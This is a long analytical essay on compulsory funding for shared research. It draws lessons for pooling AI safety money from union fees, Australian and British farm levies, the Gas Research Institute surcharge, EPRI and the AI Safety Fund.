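Since 2 October 2026, a union that spends principal dues on either restricted activity has faced a fine of $5,000 to $50,000. Several unions have asked Quebec's Superior Court to strike the law down. Lévesque (2026) reports in *Gouvernance syndicale* that the CSN, a large union federation, considers its political spending a form of expression and says the law also violates freedom of association. L'Écho de Laval's *Gouvernance syndicale* (2026) reports that a union representing government lawyers and notaries had joined the challenges by mid-October.

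These lawsuits challenge the validity of a law, so a union that began one after the law passed can no longer use newly collected principal dues to pay for it, although it can spend dues it already held on 1 April. This could make the restriction itself harder for unions to contest, which seems a serious flaw whatever one thinks of their other political spending.

### What happens when payment becomes optional

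Alito and Kagan disagreed partly over a factual question, how well unions can manage without compulsory fees. Much of the evidence comes from American states, which since 1947 have been free to pass right-to-work laws. These laws forbid contracts that require workers to pay a union.

Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, studied five states that adopted right-to-work laws between 2011 and 2017: Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin, West Virginia and Kentucky. Using a large household survey for 2007 to 2019, they compared changes in these states with changes in states that never had a right-to-work law. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. In the adopting states, the share of workers with a union contract fell by 1.7 percentage points in the year of adoption and by 4.0 points after five years, relative to the other states.

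They measured the share of workers whom unions cover, whether or not those workers pay. A fall therefore means that fewer workers have a union contract, not just that more workers in existing units are free riding. This is what one would expect if unions with less money lost some workplaces and organised fewer new ones. Coverage fell by about 1.9 points on average over the whole period after adoption, with a drop of 6.2 points among public employees and 0.8 points in the private sector.

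Wisconsin accounts for much of the public-sector result. Its 2011 law, known as Act 10, ended compulsory fees for most public employees, but it also severely limited what their unions could bargain over and required the unions to win a vote every year to keep their status. When Fortin and colleagues left out Wisconsin's public sector, the estimated effects became much smaller and often statistically insignificant. They regard their main results as an upper bound on the effect of right-to-work laws alone. The five-year figure comes mostly from the early adopters, since Kentucky's law was less than three years old when the data ended.

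Fortin and colleagues also compared industries within states. Unions covered about half of the workers in education and public administration in states without right-to-work laws, but less than a quarter in right-to-work states. The difference was much smaller in industries with few union members anywhere. After adjusting for the characteristics of workers and jobs, they found that coverage in construction, education and public administration was about 20 points lower in right-to-work states, relative to the least unionised industries. This gap is much larger than the one in the five recent adopters, but it probably includes other influences. North Carolina, for example, also forbids public employers to sign union contracts.

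Research on earlier laws is no more conclusive. Fortin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ellwood and Fine that found a long-run fall of 5 to 10 points after states adopted right-to-work laws between 1951 and 1977. Farber and colleagues re-examined the question in 2021 with newer methods and found no significant effect.

Lower wages would suggest that workers lost some of the benefit as well. Fortin and colleagues estimate that the recent laws reduced wages by a little over 1%, though with considerable uncertainty. In *Wage and Employment Effects of Right-to-Work Laws in the 2010s*, Wexler (2022) used employers' administrative records and also found lower earnings, mostly in highly unionised industries, with no significant change in employment. In *The Effects of "Right to Work" Laws on Wages*, Rinz found that the laws that followed the 1947 Act probably lowered wages slightly on average.

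*Janus* provides a cleaner test in one respect, because it ended compulsory fees in about half the states on a single day. Some of the damage was immediate. People who had paid fees without joining simply stopped paying, and DiSalvo and Hartney (2022) report what this cost the two big teachers' unions:

| Union | Fee payers lost | Annual revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| American Federation of Teachers | 82,713 | About $18 million |
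| National Education Association | About 88,000 | At least $32 million |

The National Education Association lost about a tenth of its annual budget. But the workers who stopped paying had already declined to join, so the loss doesn't show whether members would leave once leaving saved them all of their dues. DiSalvo argues that compulsory fees had artificially raised membership, since most workers who had to pay anyway might as well join. If so, Rand was right to hope that the fees would lead workers to join, but we would also expect some of those members to have left after *Janus*.

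Two years later, Bloomberg Law's *Unions Fend Off Membership Exodus in 2 Years Since Janus Ruling* (2020) found from unions' federal disclosures that they had largely avoided mass departures. An article from the American Bar Association also concludes, from official survey data, that campaigns to persuade members to leave made little difference. But the Mackinac Center, a conservative think tank that has run one of those campaigns, requested payroll records from hundreds of public bodies and reports that slightly more than one in five government workers have resigned from their unions since the ruling. It estimates that the unions' revenue is down by $733 million a year.

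The Mackinac Center has an obvious interest in a high figure, but payroll records are a good source. The Manhattan Institute (2022), which is also conservative, suspects that surveys and unions' own reports overstate membership. Academic studies are only now appearing. Bagchi (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus*, obtained public records from the largest jurisdictions in the affected states and found that membership declined. *Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (2026), a Princeton thesis, used survey data from 2002 to 2025 to compare 23 affected jurisdictions with 22 states where public employees already did not have to pay. It found that free riding hardly changed at first.

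These findings are compatible with a slow decline. Existing members may keep paying out of habit or loyalty, while new employees, who have to opt in, join less often. The Manhattan Institute adds that some unions steadied their finances by raising dues. This can work for a while, but it means members save more by leaving.

The official national figures are less dramatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) counts 14.7 million union members in 2025. EPI, a think tank with close links to unions, puts the number of workers represented by a union at 16.5 million in *Union membership rose in 2025*. About 1.8 million represented workers, or one in nine, were therefore not members. Not all of them are free riders, because some private-sector workers still have to pay fees without joining. The Bureau also cautions that the 2025 figures omit October, when a government shutdown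 prevented the survey.

Most workers represented by unions are members, even though millions could legally stop paying and keep the benefits. A simple reading of Olson would predict far more free riding. Workers may keep paying because of friendships at work, a sense of obligation or private benefits such as legal help, and because each would save fairly little by stopping. Frontier AI developers compete with one another, and their contributions might run to millions of dollars, so they would probably have weaker reasons to keep paying. Because there are so few of them, a fund would also lose a much larger share of its income with each departure than a union loses when one member leaves.

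## Farm levies that pay for research

Several countries require farmers by law to pay for shared research, but not to join the organisation that carries it out. This is probably the closest existing arrangement to a Rand formula for an industry. Australia has one of the most developed versions. Its 15 rural research and development corporations serve producers of everything from eggs to timber and manage about A$800 million a year, according to Rural RDCs' *Empowering Rural Industries*.

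The argument for making levies compulsory is again that this prevents free riding. The *Guide to agricultural levy proposals* (2026), from Australia's agriculture department (DAFF), describes a plant industry whose voluntary levy was raising productivity until growers realised they could have the results for nothing. Contributions then fell, and so did the productivity gains. Farmers are also the kind of large group that worried Olson. About 76% of Australia's broadacre farms, which grow crops or graze animals over large areas, turn over less than A$1 million a year, so few could pay for a research programme alone.

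### How an Australian levy works

An industry body, such as a growers' association, usually proposes a new levy. The body must show that those who pay for the research cannot keep the benefits to themselves, and then propose a rate, a definition of the product and a list of who must pay. It must also consult everyone who would have to pay, including farmers who aren't members.

The association then has to show majority support, and the government generally recommends a ballot to do this. Each payer has one vote, and a majority means half plus one of those who vote. The association can also report how much of the industry's production the voters on each side account for, but only as supporting evidence. Payers have at least 30 business days to object after the proposal goes to the agriculture minister, who may reject it even if payers voted for it. If the minister agrees, the Governor-General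 normally makes a regulation, which parliament can overturn. The government can also start the process itself if it thinks a levy is in the public interest.

A buyer, selling agent or abattoir usually deducts the levy when the farmer sells the product and forwards it to the department, which recovers its costs and pays the rest to the research corporation. This system resembles the check-off at Ford and exists for a similar reason, since collecting from a few hundred buyers is easier than collecting from tens of thousands of farms.

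The government then generally pays half of a corporation's eligible research spending, up to a legal limit, as DAFF's *Research and development corporations* explains. AgriFutures Australia's *About your levy* gives the usual limit as 0.5% of the value of the industry's production. An industry with A$1 billion of production could therefore receive up to A$5 million, which would cover half of an A$10 million research budget. Farmers would have to pay the full cost of any research beyond that. The government does not match spending on marketing.

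A match on these terms would not have persuaded the five AI developers in the earlier example to contribute voluntarily. Each private dollar would have bought $2 of research, worth only $0.80 to the developer that paid it. Australia combines the match with a compulsory levy, and the match presumably makes farmers more willing to vote for the levy.

Farmers vote on the levy, but each corporation's board chooses the projects. Its funding agreement requires it to consult the industry, fund a balanced range of work and show results. The agreement also restricts "agri-political activity", such as campaigning on farm policy. The limits on what the levy may fund are therefore set by contract before anyone has paid, and Justice La Forest did not want to leave that question to the courts.

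### The wool levy

Australian wool growers help fund their industry's research corporation, Australian Wool Innovation, through a levy of 1.5% of what they receive for their wool. They vote on the rate every three years, and zero is one of the options. The corporation's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records A$31.2 million in levy income for the year and A$14.5 million from the government.

In the latest vote, in November 2024, the corporation's board asked for an increase to 2%. That rate led on first preferences with 37.85% of votes, against 37.35% for the existing 1.5%. But growers could rank the options, and Australian Wool Innovation's *2024 WoolPoll result* (2024) reports that 56% favoured 1.5% after the less popular ones were eliminated. The levy stayed at 1.5%, and the board had to plan about A$13 million of cuts. Only 18.5% of eligible growers voted, the lowest turnout in the poll's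 history, according to Sim (2024), in *Australian growers' WoolPoll vote maintains levy at 1.5pc*.

The wool vote departs from the one-vote-per-payer rule for new levies. Growers get one vote for every A$100 of levy they paid over the previous three years, so larger farms get more votes. About half of levy payers get no vote because they paid less than A$100 in that time.

Growers who pay the levy must apply separately to become members, or shareholders, of the corporation if they want a say at its annual meetings, and few do. Australian Wool Innovation's *Annual Operating Plan 2026–27* reports more than 91,000 levy payers but only about 13,800 shareholders, down from 17,364 in June 2024. Compulsory payment has not had the effect on membership that Rand hoped for, perhaps because a share pays no dividend and growers can vote on the levy without one.

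A percentage levy also produces unsteady income. Wool levy receipts fell by 15% in 2024–25, and the corporation closed a fund it had set aside for new opportunities. Wool prices then rose by 37–45% between July 2025 and the following March, and Australian Wool Innovation's *May 2026 WICP communique and AWI business unit update* (2026) shows income ahead of budget. A fixed charge per kilogram or per animal is steadier but loses value to inflation.

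Marketing, not research, is the largest item in the wool budget. In 2024–25 the corporation spent A$60.7 million, including A$26.5 million on marketing and A$9.4 million on its sheep production work. Like research, advertising helps growers who didn't pay for it, but it has caused far more legal trouble.

### Who controls the message

Much of the money from American farm levies, also known as check-offs, goes to promotion. Under a 1985 law, anyone who sells cattle in the United States pays $1 per animal, and importers pay an equivalent charge. The buyer usually deducts the dollar from the sale price. Some of the money pays for research into nutrition and food safety, but a large part goes on advertising, including the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Cattle producers approved the levy by a large majority in 1988. There are no regular votes on it, but the agriculture secretary may hold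 another vote if at least a tenth of producers ask for one.

Mushroom producers paid a similar levy under a 1990 law. One producer, United Foods, refused to pay because most of the money funded advertisements for mushrooms in general, and the company wanted customers to believe its own were better. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that forcing the company to pay for this advertising violated its freedom of speech.

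The Court had reached the opposite result four years earlier in a case about California peaches, nectarines and plums. Growers of those fruits already worked under broad marketing rules that limited competition among them, and advertising was a small part of the scheme. Mushroom producers competed freely and did little together except advertise. Justice Anthony Kennedy drew on *Abood*, in which bargaining justified bringing the workers together. The mushroom levy had no comparable purpose apart from the speech itself.

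In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Court upheld the beef levy, again by 6–3, although it too paid mainly for generic advertising. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the advertisements were the government's own speech, which citizens can't refuse to fund merely because they disagree with it. Congress had decided the general message, and the agriculture secretary had the final say over every advertisement. It made no difference that the money came from cattle sellers and not from taxpayers in general.

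Much the same argument might have saved the mushroom levy, but the government's lawyers had raised it too late for the Court to consider. The two rulings therefore differ more because of how the government defended each levy than because of any difference between mushrooms and beef. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted the same argument when it upheld advertising by several state beef councils, which had signed agreements letting the agriculture department approve the advertising.

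Justice David Souter objected in *Johanns* that the advertisements credited "America's Beef Producers", so viewers didn't know the government was behind them. Voters can hardly hold a government to account for speech that they don't know is its own. His objection seems right. The ruling is also awkward for research bodies, because a levy that pays for public messages is safest in American law when officials control those messages, yet people have good reason to trust a research body more when officials don't control what it publishes. The problem is smaller for laboratory work, because paying for an experiment doesn't obviously endorse an opinion. It would be greater for a body that published policy recommendations, especially since *Janus* has strengthened the legal position of people who object to paying for speech.

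### What the research returns

Supporters of the Australian system often cite high returns. According to growAG's *Australian research and development corporations*, every dollar invested in agricultural research brings farmers almost A$8 over ten years. If all A$8 arrived at the end of the tenth year, the return would be about 23% a year. However, the figure describes agricultural research in general, and levies pay for only part of that.

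Economists mostly calculate such numbers in one of two ways. Some take a sample of finished projects, estimate how much each one cut costs or raised yields, and multiply by the number of farms that adopted the results. They have to guess what farmers would have done without the research, and a sample of successful projects will make the whole programme look better than it was. Others compare changes in an industry's productivity with its research spending in earlier years. This includes the failures, but they have to separate the effect of research from the effects of weather, prices and discoveries made abroad, and the result depends on how long they assume the benefits take to arrive.

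The reported return also depends on how it is calculated. Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research and Development*, recalculated more than 2,000 published estimates. The conventional measure implicitly assumes that beneficiaries can reinvest their gains at the same high rate. Under a more modest assumption, the median return fell from 39% a year to just under 10%, which is still a good return.

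Estimates for individual practices can also mislead. Australian Wool Innovation reports a 400% return on scanning pregnant ewes and managing them according to the results. This is the farmer's return from using the technique, so it doesn't include the cost of the research or of projects that produced nothing useful.

A high return is not enough to justify the public subsidy, because farmers might have paid for the same research without it. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, raised this issue in its 2011 report, *Rural Research and Development Corporations*. It wanted to move some of the public money to a new body for broader rural research and have most existing corporations concentrate on work that directly benefited their industries. It expected farmers to contribute slightly more in response, so total funding might rise. DAFF's *Ministerial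 statement* records that the Commission also wanted to halve the limit on matching to 0.25% of production, and that the government refused.

None of these estimates measures the effect of the levy, because that would require knowing how much research an industry would have paid for without one. Events in Britain have since come closer to a test, though a messy one.

### Britain's growers vote against their levies

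The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB) is a British public body that collects levies from several branches of farming. Under its rules, payers could demand a ballot on whether a levy should continue. Three growers in Lincolnshire did so for horticulture in 2020, as The Press and Journal's *Horticulture growers demand immediate end to AHDB levy* recounts, and potato growers soon had a ballot of their own. Both results came in early 2021. FarmingUK's *Growers reject continuation of AHDB's horticulture levy* and Cunningham, in *Majority vote against continuation of potato levy*, give these figures:

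| | Horticulture | Potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 69% | 64% |
| Against the levy, counting each payer once | 61% | 66.4% |
| Against the levy, weighted by the amount paid | 43% | 63.2% |

The potato result was clear on either count. The horticulture levy would have survived under a rule like the one for Australian wool, because the growers who paid most of the money wanted to keep it. Needs also varied between crops. Fruitnet's *Hort growers vote to scrap AHDB levy* reports majorities in favour of the levy among growers of tree fruit, soft fruit and mushrooms, while 72% of growers of hardy nursery plants voted against it. Because the vote covered all of horticulture, the first three groups lost the levy too.

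The main complaint was poor value. Ali Capper of the National Farmers' Union thought many growers felt "disappointed or disengaged" with how the board spent their money. After the potato vote, the AHDB's chair, Nicholas Saphir, acknowledged that most of the industry did not think it got enough for its levy, according to Farmers Weekly's *Potato growers vote overwhelmingly to scrap AHDB levy*. Growers were also short of money, so it is hard to know how many voters thought the research was bad, how many could no longer afford it, and how many expected someone else to fund it.

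Ministers did not have to follow the ballots, but they accepted the results and abolished both levies in 2022. According to the parliamentary debate in Hansard's *Draft Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022), the AHDB lost around £13 million of its £57 million annual income, and some of its staff lost their jobs. The James Hutton Institute in Scotland temporarily took over two potato services, one tracking blight and the other monitoring aphids. The AHDB agreed that until 2023 it would keep helping horticultural growers get special permission to use certain pesticides, while the industry argued over who should do this afterwards.

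Ministers hoped that growers would replace the levies with subscriptions, voluntary levies or small syndicates for particular crops. Rebecca Pow, the minister who presented the order, argued that voluntary money was more flexible because public spending rules do not apply to it. Daniel Zeichner, speaking for the opposition, feared that large producers would buy the research they wanted and keep it to themselves. If that happened, the research would become a club good instead of a public good, and small growers would be excluded.

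By May 2022, growers had kept some of the most urgent services going but had not agreed how to pay for longer-term research. The theory of free riding predicts this result, although a year was a short time to build a replacement. Soft fruit growers, who had voted to keep the levy, had a better chance of organising a voluntary one than growers who had never valued it.

### Rand's conditions and the levy vote

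Wool is a good case to set against Rand's conditions, because its growers vote regularly and most of them are not shareholders.

| Rand's condition | The Australian wool levy |
|---|---|
| Defined bargaining unit | Met. The levy covers people who sell Australian wool. |
| Admitted common benefit | Partly met. A majority of votes supports the levy, but the objectors have admitted nothing. |
| Agent chosen by majority and replaceable | Partly met. Growers vote on the rate, not on which body receives the money. |
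| Fee equal to members' dues | Met. Shareholders and other growers pay the same percentage. |
| Open membership | Mostly met. Growers can generally become shareholders once they have paid A$100 over three years. |
| Collection at source | Met. |
| Duties, with the fee at risk | Mostly met. A funding agreement sets the duties, and growers can vote for a rate of zero. |
| Non-members' vote on strikes | No direct equivalent, but growers who are not shareholders can vote on the levy. |

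The corporation keeps a year's operating costs in reserve in case the levy and the government's contribution suddenly stop. The American beef levy is further from Rand's model because the agriculture secretary appoints the members of the national beef board and producers have no regular opportunity to end the levy.

Wool growers have more say over what they pay than the non-members at Ford, who could vote on a strike but not on the dues. A majority of growers can vote for a levy that binds everyone, including those who disagree, much as a bargaining agent can agree a price for a whole group. The majority can also withdraw its consent later. But growers can't negotiate through a ballot, so once the vote is over they have to rely on their associations to press for different projects or complain about bad ones, and those associations do not necessarily represent everyone who pays.

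Another weakness of the British ballots was that a grower who wanted a better research board could only vote to keep the existing levy or abolish it, whereas workers at Ford could replace their union with another. The 2022 order gave the AHDB's remaining levy payers, including dairy and cereal farmers, a vote on priorities at least every five years. They can use it to influence how much the board raises and how it spends the money, without having to threaten to abolish the levy.

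## The Gas Research Institute and its compulsory surcharge

American gas pipeline companies ended the Gas Research Institute's surcharge by threatening to leave the institute, after competition had made the surcharge expensive for them. It was much larger than the two farm levies that British growers ended by vote. Competition of this kind hardly mattered at Ford, because paying dues was a condition of the job and nobody could get hired by offering to skip them.

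### How the surcharge worked

The United States was short of natural gas for much of the 1970s, and federal regulators thought the industry's research was too scattered to do much about the shortage. They encouraged companies to form a joint research body and offered to approve its whole programme in advance. In 1976 the industry set up the Gas Research Institute (GRI), which planned research and paid laboratories, universities and others to carry it out.

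The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates pipelines that cross state lines, approved GRI's first programme in 1978. GRI's member pipelines then added the same small surcharge to the price of every unit of gas they carried, according to FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997). Each year FERC reviewed GRI's budget, five-year plan and surcharge. Crow's *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (1992) puts that year's surcharge at 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet, which supported a $200 million budget.

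The pipelines themselves paid almost nothing at first. FERC let them add the surcharge to the maximum price it set, so customers had to pay it and the pipelines only passed the money on. The check-off at Ford worked in much the same way, except that Ford had to deduct the dues. A pipeline could resign from GRI and stop collecting the surcharge, as the federal appeals court ruling in *Public Utilities Commission of the State of California v. FERC* (D.C. Circuit, 1994) makes clear.

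FERC wanted to spread the cost "over the broadest possible base" because it expected gas users in general to benefit. Customers had no vote on the charge, but FERC urged GRI to set up an advisory council that included consumer and environmental interests. The courts asked for more proof of benefit than Rand did, since he had refused to measure what each worker gained. In 1989 the same appeals court told FERC to check that GRI's research would help the classes of customer paying for it.

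Some of the research was clearly useful. *Direct Testimony of Ronald Edelstein* (2006) describes a home furnace that was more than 96% efficient, when 60–70% was typical. GRI also studied how plastic pipes crack and how to join them. Plastic pipe costs about half as much as coated steel, and its share of new gas mains rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Another project dealt with corrosion in newer furnaces. Each part of the system was acceptable alone, but when the parts worked together, moisture condensed and damaged the metal. The problem didn't clearly belong to the furnace manufacturers, the vent installers or the gas companies, so GRI designed better parts and wrote guidelines for installing the vents.

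Edelstein estimates that the benefits of GRI's work were eight times its costs. He worked for GRI's successor and was asking Missouri's regulator to let a gas company fund more research, so the figure warrants some caution.

### How competition undermined it

In the late 1980s, competition spread through the gas market, and many customers could demand prices below FERC's maximum. A pipeline in GRI still owed its full share of the institute's costs, regardless of how much it collected.

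Suppose the maximum price for some quantity of gas is $1.00 before a 5-cent surcharge. A pipeline whose customers have no other supplier charges $1.05, sends 5 cents to GRI and keeps the full dollar. If a competitor offers the gas for 99 cents, the pipeline has to match that price and keeps only 94 cents after paying GRI, while a competitor outside GRI keeps all 99 cents.

United Gas Pipe Line dropped the surcharge in 1991 to compete with single-state pipelines outside the scheme. In early 1992, ANR Pipeline asked to do the same. It praised GRI's work but argued that its own shareholders were now paying for research intended to benefit consumers. Both companies resigned, and many others threatened to follow.

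GRI proposed a way to keep them, and FERC accepted it for 1993. A pipeline that cut its price could now take the discount out of the surcharge first and send GRI only what was left. The D.C. Circuit illustrates the new rule with the same $1.00 price and 5-cent surcharge. The table compares it with the old one:

| Price the customer pays | GRI receives, old rule | Pipeline keeps, old rule | GRI receives, new rule | Pipeline keeps, new rule |
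|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.05 | 5 cents | $1.00 | 5 cents | $1.00 |
| $1.03 | 5 cents | $0.98 | 3 cents | $1.00 |
| $0.99 | 5 cents | $0.94 | Nothing | $0.99 |

The new rule protected the pipelines at the expense of customers who couldn't bargain. GRI expected discounts to cost it $43 million in 1993, and planned to recover this through an extra charge on customers who reserved pipeline capacity, such as local gas companies. Two state agencies, from California and Ohio, went to court on behalf of households, who would pay more.

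They lost. The court reasoned that FERC could do little except agree, given "the loaded gun the pipelines were pointing at GRI." The judges remarked in passing that the later settlement, which set the charges for 1994 and 1995, resembled a collective bargaining agreement. If so, the pipelines had by far the strongest bargaining position, since nobody in the case argued that FERC could force them to contribute.

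### A fee without membership

By 1997 another pipeline wanted to leave, and FERC had concluded that GRI could not survive on voluntary funding. FERC proposed a surcharge on all gas carried by interstate pipelines, whether or not they belonged to GRI, and ruled out discounts. The proposal closely resembled the Rand formula, because every pipeline would have to collect the fee without having to join.

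The compulsory money could pay only for "core" research, meaning work with benefits that spread widely among gas consumers and that no part of the industry could easily keep for itself. GRI identified $90 million of such projects in its 1997 programme. Research that mainly helped one kind of company would depend on voluntary payments, and GRI suggested giving the customers who contributed a say in managing that money. The same division would suit AI safety research, although someone would have to decide which projects counted as core.

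Commissioner Donald Santa supported consulting on the plan but had serious doubts about it. Regulators had approved the original surcharge when they controlled gas prices and feared shortages, and the market had since changed completely. Santa also asked why gas research needed a compulsory charge when electricity companies had long funded a similar institute without one.

FERC never put the plan into effect. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) reports that opposition forced a negotiated settlement, which allowed GRI these amounts from the industry:

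| Year | Funding for GRI |
|---|---|
| 1998 | $164 million |
| 1999 | $132 million |
| 2000 | $98 million |
| 2001 | Up to $70 million |
| 2002 to 2004 | Up to $60 million a year |

From 2001 the surcharge could fund only core research, and it had to end by 31 December 2004. GRI combined with an older research body in 2000 to form the Gas Technology Institute (GTI), which asked in 2004 for a new surcharge worth $48 million a year. According to *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004), the American Gas Association and the US transport department supported the request, while gas producers and industrial customers opposed it.

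FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) rejected the request, mainly because GRI had promised to give up the surcharge and its successor was bound by that promise. FERC added that making people pay for the research was unjustified if it could not attract enough voluntary support.

This gets the free-rider problem backwards, as the earlier example of five AI developers shows. Opposition from so many payers was better evidence against the surcharge, because people who valued the research but hoped others would fund it should have welcomed a charge on everyone. Even this evidence was imperfect, since GTI's proposal still allowed discounts and would not have charged everyone equally.

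Voluntary funding did not fully replace the surcharge. FERC observed that GTI was obtaining about $42 million a year for research, roughly a fifth of GRI's 1992 budget before adjusting for inflation. Some compulsory funding survived at state level. Edelstein reports that by 2006 about 20 states allowed at least one local gas company to fund research through its customers' bills. Such charges probably lasted longer there partly because households usually can't choose which company delivers their gas.

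### The electricity industry's voluntary institute

Santa drew the comparison with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the American electricity industry founded in 1972. EPRI has relied on voluntary contributions, but the threat of a compulsory charge helped create it.

A blackout in 1965 left 30 million people in the United States and Canada without power, and politicians began to ask whether electricity companies were doing enough research. In 1971 Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings proposed a federal agency to do the research, funded by a small tax on every kilowatt-hour sold. EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) describes how Shearon Harris, the president of the private utilities' trade association, persuaded the senators to wait a year. Harris promised to support their bill if the industry failed to set up its own institute.

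Many utility executives were reluctant and wanted to know how soon a million dollars would produce something their customers could appreciate. Harris could tell them that unless they created their own body within a year, the government would probably create one outside their control. A member of the group that had planned the research later called Magnuson's bill "the stick", according to EPRI Journal's *EPRI's 20th Anniversary* (1993). By 1978 EPRI had a budget of more than $220 million.

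The threat doesn't fully explain this success, because each utility could still have left the others to pay. But the national association of state regulators backed the plan, and utilities could recover their contributions through customers' bills. As local monopolies, they risked little by raising prices slightly. Even so, EPRI's members had only about 70% of the country's generating capacity (EPRI 1981). Nonmembers could still learn from much of the work, since EPRI supplied technical information to the public on request.

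Competition then reduced EPRI's funding, much as it had reduced GRI's. A 1992 law opened the wholesale electricity market to more competition, and utilities began cutting costs to prepare for it. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from the US Congress's audit office, reports that contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996. Twelve of the 80 utilities the auditors contacted had left, and most of the others were paying less. Many were moving their money into research that would bring quick returns and that they could keep to themselves.

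GRI's income declined more slowly, from $200 million in 1992 to the $164 million agreed for 1998. The surcharge therefore seems to have withstood competition better than voluntary contributions did, at least until the industry agreed to abolish it. But EPRI survived, and EPRI Journal's *An Enduring Mission* (2022) reports that it was working with 450 energy companies in 45 countries.

Some utility research managers and officials suggested a charge on all electricity entering the grid, so that companies that did not fund research would gain no advantage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Support for the Power Industry* proposed requiring every gas and electricity supplier to spend a minimum amount on basic research, while letting each choose which non-profit institute received the money or pay into a government fund instead. At 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, this requirement would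 have raised about $1 billion a year from electricity alone. It would have removed the advantage of not paying without guaranteeing any one institute an income. Rand had feared that a guaranteed income could make an organisation complacent.

### Could rivals undercut AI developers?

A levy is unlikely to last if companies that pay it lose customers to companies that don't. This competition gave interstate pipelines a reason to leave GRI, and their threats to leave gave them most of their power over it. But competition was not the only reason the surcharge ended. FERC's 1997 plan would have stopped pipelines from gaining an advantage by leaving, and it still met strong opposition.

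AI developers face a similar problem with rivals in other countries. A government could charge foreign companies on what they sell to its residents, much as the American beef levy charges importers. Foreign and domestic developers would then face the same charge in the home market, but domestic developers would still be at a disadvantage when competing abroad.

A levy is harder to collect on freely downloadable models. Their developers may earn nothing from a download, and a business can run its copy on its own computers, so there may be no sale to deduct a fee from. A government could collect from cloud companies that run these models for customers, but this would give some customers a reason to run the models themselves. A free model that meets a customer's needs could weaken a levy much as pipelines outside GRI weakened its surcharge.

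In other respects AI developers are better placed than the pipelines were. Gas is much the same from any pipeline, so a small difference in price can win a customer. AI models vary far more in quality, and a developer with a clearly better one could probably afford a modest fee. The $20 million contribution in the earlier example would be only 2% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Developers could also use the safety research in their own products, whereas the pipelines saw GRI's work as mainly for consumers. These advantages would shrink if free models nearly matched the best paid ones, or if the fee were much larger.

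A government might try to avoid these difficulties by copying the senators, who threatened a tax and let the industry organise itself. This could well get a research fund started. But the utilities that built EPRI were monopolies that could pass the cost to their customers, and many cut their contributions as soon as competition approached. AI developers already compete, so they would have a reason to cut theirs once the threat of a tax receded.

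## The AI Safety Fund: pooled money without compulsion

Frontier developers already voluntarily pay for some shared safety research. In October 2023, four of them joined several philanthropic donors to set up the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers. It has raised about $12 million and awarded most of it. Olson's theory predicts roughly this for a small group.

### The Frontier Model Forum

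The four companies were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three months earlier they had founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that develops safety practices, supports research and helps its members share information. Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

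The Forum is harder to join than the union at Ford was. A company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews could delay or stop a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires the company to promise to help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. This gives the Forum some protection against sudden departures like those that troubled the gas institute.

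The Frontier Model Forum's tax filing on the website Siviq shows that members paid $2 million in dues in the year to June 2024, and that each voting member may appoint one director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $3 million for the next year. Both totals are consistent with an equal fee of $500,000 per member, with four members paying in the first year and six in the second, though neither document states the fee.

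A company that doesn't join the Frontier Model Forum saves the fee and can still read most of what the Forum writes. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks.

### What the fund has paid for

The money for grants is separate from the dues. It came from the four founding companies and from donors including Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. So far there have been two rounds:

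| Round | Recipients | Total | Average grant | How the fund chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 2024 | 12 | $4 million | About $333,000 | By invitation |
| Second, 2025 | 11 | $5.2 million | About $473,000 | From over 100 proposals |

The two rounds leave at most $2.8 million, minus the fund's running costs to date. The Forum intends to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

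It is unclear whether Amazon and Meta have paid into the fund. The Frontier Model Forum names only its four founders as corporate supporters, but a list of the original backers could easily omit a later contribution. The Forum did not mention the fund when it announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. Both companies had to promise financial support for the Forum's safety work, but they could have provided it through their dues alone.

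One of the first grants helped SecureBio, a biosecurity group, develop the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Another early grant went to Nemesys Insights, which wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with the successive steps of a bacterial attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that safety teams, regulators and academics can use the virology test. The bacterial prompts first had to go through a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous.

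Developers outside the Forum's six members also benefit from this work. Reflection AI, for example, used the virology test on Beam, the freely downloadable model described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This is free riding in the narrow sense, but the fund's backers should welcome it. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is especially valuable, and Reflection might have skipped the test if it had been expensive.

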